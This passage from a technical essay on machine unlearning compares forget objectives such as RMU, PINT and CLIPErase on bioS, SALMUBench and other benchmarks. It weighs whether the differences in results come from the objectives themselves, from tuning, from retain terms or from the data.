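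RMU's 19% is low even allowing for the majors missing from the retain set. Half of the tested people had their majors in that set, so a model that kept just those would have scored at least 50%. The RMU model must have lost most of the majors it was trained to keep, at least in the new wordings.

RMU's loss function helps explain why. Let $z_1,\ldots,z_m$ be the activations from which the model predicts the forgotten tokens, and let $\bar z$ be their average. The forget term then splits into two parts:

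$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\lVert z_j-cu\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar z-cu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2.$$

The first part moves the average to the random target $cu$. The second reaches zero only when all the activations are identical. The activations after a question about Isabelle Naomi Ashton's occupation would then be the same as for everyone else, so they could no longer contain anything that identifies her. The model uses many of the same weights to identify her when it answers questions about her major, so it is likely to fail on those too.

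PINT makes a weaker demand. It passes each activation through a function $\phi$ that captures the shape of a distribution as well as its average, and minimizes

$$\sum_v\left(\frac{m_v}{m}\right)^2\lVert\bar\phi_v-\bar\phi\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, which in bioS are the eight occupations, $m_v$ is the number of positions followed by $v$, and $\bar\phi_v$ is the average of $\phi$ over those positions. The loss is zero when managers, doctors and the other groups have the same distribution of activations, even if two managers have different activations. Because every occupation has the same mix of majors, the activations can encode a person's major without revealing their occupation.

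Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small RMU forget loss guarantees a small PINT forget loss, but that the reverse need not hold. Changing RMU's learning rate or $c$ doesn't alter this, because activations are always identical when RMU's forget term is at its minimum. A higher retain weight can only keep the model from reaching that minimum.

In a related result, Wang and colleagues, who did not work on PINT, found that RMU's gradient effects on forgotten and retained data were similar in size when they applied it at three different layers and with three values of $c$. But RMU doesn't always cause heavy damage. When Wybitul and colleagues removed biology from small models, RMU harmed the retained topics far less than weight divergence regularization did. Activation collapse probably matters most when the retained facts concern the same people or subjects as the forgotten ones.

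The bioS result still has weaknesses as evidence about objectives in general. It compares only two objectives, and the inventors of one of them ran the test. They list the layers they tried for RMU on TOFU but not on bioS. The even mix of majors also favors PINT. In real data, a physics degree makes some occupations more likely than others, so making activations independent of occupation would also remove some information about the degree.

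PINT also applies its retain term to the final layer, which directly determines the output, while RMU applies its retain term to an earlier layer. PINT's retain term might therefore protect the majors better regardless of which forget term is used with it. Part of the gap could come from this difference in retain terms, and the published test can't separate its effect from that of the forget terms.

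Shkabrii and colleagues also tested whether forgotten answers could be recovered from inside the models. For each method, they chose the run on TOFU's 10% forget set whose forgetting came closest to that of a retrained model. They then trained a linear classifier on retained text to predict the next token from the model's activations, and applied it to the forgotten text. It recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. The runs' outputs showed similar forgetting, so the difference lies in what remained inside the models. However, PINT trains for almost exactly this property, and the result doesn't measure forgetting on reworded questions.

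### A learning-rate sweep on images and captions

*SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) tests unlearning in CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. Its dataset pairs about 60,000 images of 774 fictitious people with captions that give the person's name and a private detail, such as a phone number. One model was trained on these pairs along with about 400 million ordinary ones, and a clean model was trained only on the ordinary ones.

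To measure forgetting, they had the model rank 2,001 captions for each face and averaged one divided by the rank of the correct caption. The score was 0.236 before unlearning, and the target was the clean model's score of 0.001. They measured general knowledge by accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs, which was 63.8% before unlearning.

Selvas-Sala and colleagues tested two simple methods across a wide range of learning rates, with the amount of training fixed. Generic Captions, which trains the model to match the faces with harmless captions, did not reach the forgetting target at any learning rate, although higher rates reduced the model's general knowledge. Negative Gradient, which uses gradient ascent on CLIP's usual loss, reached the target only at learning rates that severely damaged general knowledge.

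Generic Captions probably falls short because it never trains against the private captions. A face can move closer to a harmless caption and still lie closer to its own phone number than to anyone else's. Twenty times as much training at the method's usual learning rate didn't solve this. It lowered the retrieval score from 0.143 to 0.035, still 35 times the target, and general knowledge fell from 63.5% to 61.7%.

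Two more elaborate methods, VLUnlearn and CLIPErase, reached the target with general knowledge at 63.8% and 63.4%, but both train on retained data, unlike the two methods in the sweep. The difference may therefore come from the retain term, as it may in bioS. The sweep shows that some objectives fail at every learning rate tried, but it doesn't show that one good forget loss is better than another.

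The same benchmark includes a change of format, in which the caption contains only the name and the private detail. The table shows the average similarity between faces and captions. The last column covers people whose data was not used in unlearning.

| Model | Full captions | Name and detail only | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.322 | 0.183 | 0.321 |
| Clean model | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
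| VLUnlearn | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.210 |
| CLIPErase | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

VLUnlearn and CLIPErase both lowered the similarity for full captions, but only CLIPErase lowered it for short ones. Four times as much training changed VLUnlearn's short-caption score from 0.211 to 0.212 and CLIPErase's from 0.051 to 0.069, so the difference persisted. Neither method was selective by this measure, because both lowered the similarity as much for other people as for those the model was meant to forget. CLIPErase also lowered it far below the clean model's. The difference therefore doesn't show that CLIPErase forgets better.

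### Gaps that come from the data

Some large differences between objectives on new formats come from the training data as much as from the loss. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forget everything except one field, such as medicine. It lowers the probability of text the model itself generates and trains normally on data from that field. The paper compares this method with gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful questions and answers, combined with the same retain data.

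With medicine as the retained field, neither of two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to plainly worded questions. When the same questions were placed inside jailbreak prompts not used in training, the version unlearned on harmful data answered 21% of one test set harmfully, while the other answered none harmfully. The 21% fell to 0.6% when mathematics replaced medicine as the retained field, with the same objective and forget weight, so the apparent difference in breadth depended at least partly on the retained field.

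The forget data mattered just as much. When Sasaki and colleagues shortened the user messages in their generated text from 64 tokens to 16 and changed nothing else, harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts rose from zero to 33%. They also tuned the forget weight for their own method but report gradient ascent, the older objective, at that same weight rather than at its own best setting.

Objectives can also share a weakness on new task formats. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested gradient ascent, NPO and two kinds of refusal training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For all four, how much the model appeared to forget depended heavily on the task format. An advantage in one format is therefore weak evidence that an objective makes models forget more broadly.

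The bioS result may also depend on how the model learned the facts. The model learned each fact in four wordings, and *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that varied wording made facts easier to unlearn. Forgetting might therefore spread less readily in a model that learned each fact from a single sentence. This doesn't explain why the model forgot the majors under RMU but not under PINT, since both methods started from the same model.

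### What would show that the objective is responsible

Researchers could check whether two objectives still differ after tuning by tuning both thoroughly and comparing them at equal utility. Both objectives would use the same model, data, retain term and set of trainable weights. The researchers would widen each hyperparameter search until the best settings were no longer at the edge of the range tried. They would then rerun those settings with new random seeds and test the resulting models on held-out phrasings of both the forgotten facts and closely related retained ones.

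If models trained with objectives A and B both keep 90% of the retained facts, but still answer 10% of the forgotten ones under A and 30% under B, A has an advantage at that level of retention. If doubling B's hyperparameter search lowers its 30% to 12%, most of the gap came from tuning. If B's figure only falls to about 29%, and A also leads when the models keep 95% or 80% of the retained facts, the objective is the best explanation. The same result on a second model and on real facts would show that the advantage isn't specific to one model or one artificial dataset.

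bioS already has held-out phrasings, closely related retained facts and a gap far larger than the likely variation between seeds. The most useful addition would be to run RMU's forget term at the final layer with PINT's retain term. If accuracy on the majors still fell to about 19%, the collapse of activations would be responsible. If it stayed near 97%, the advantage would come from where PINT applies its retain term. Researchers with no method of their own in the comparison would ideally run this test, and give RMU at least as long a search as PINT.
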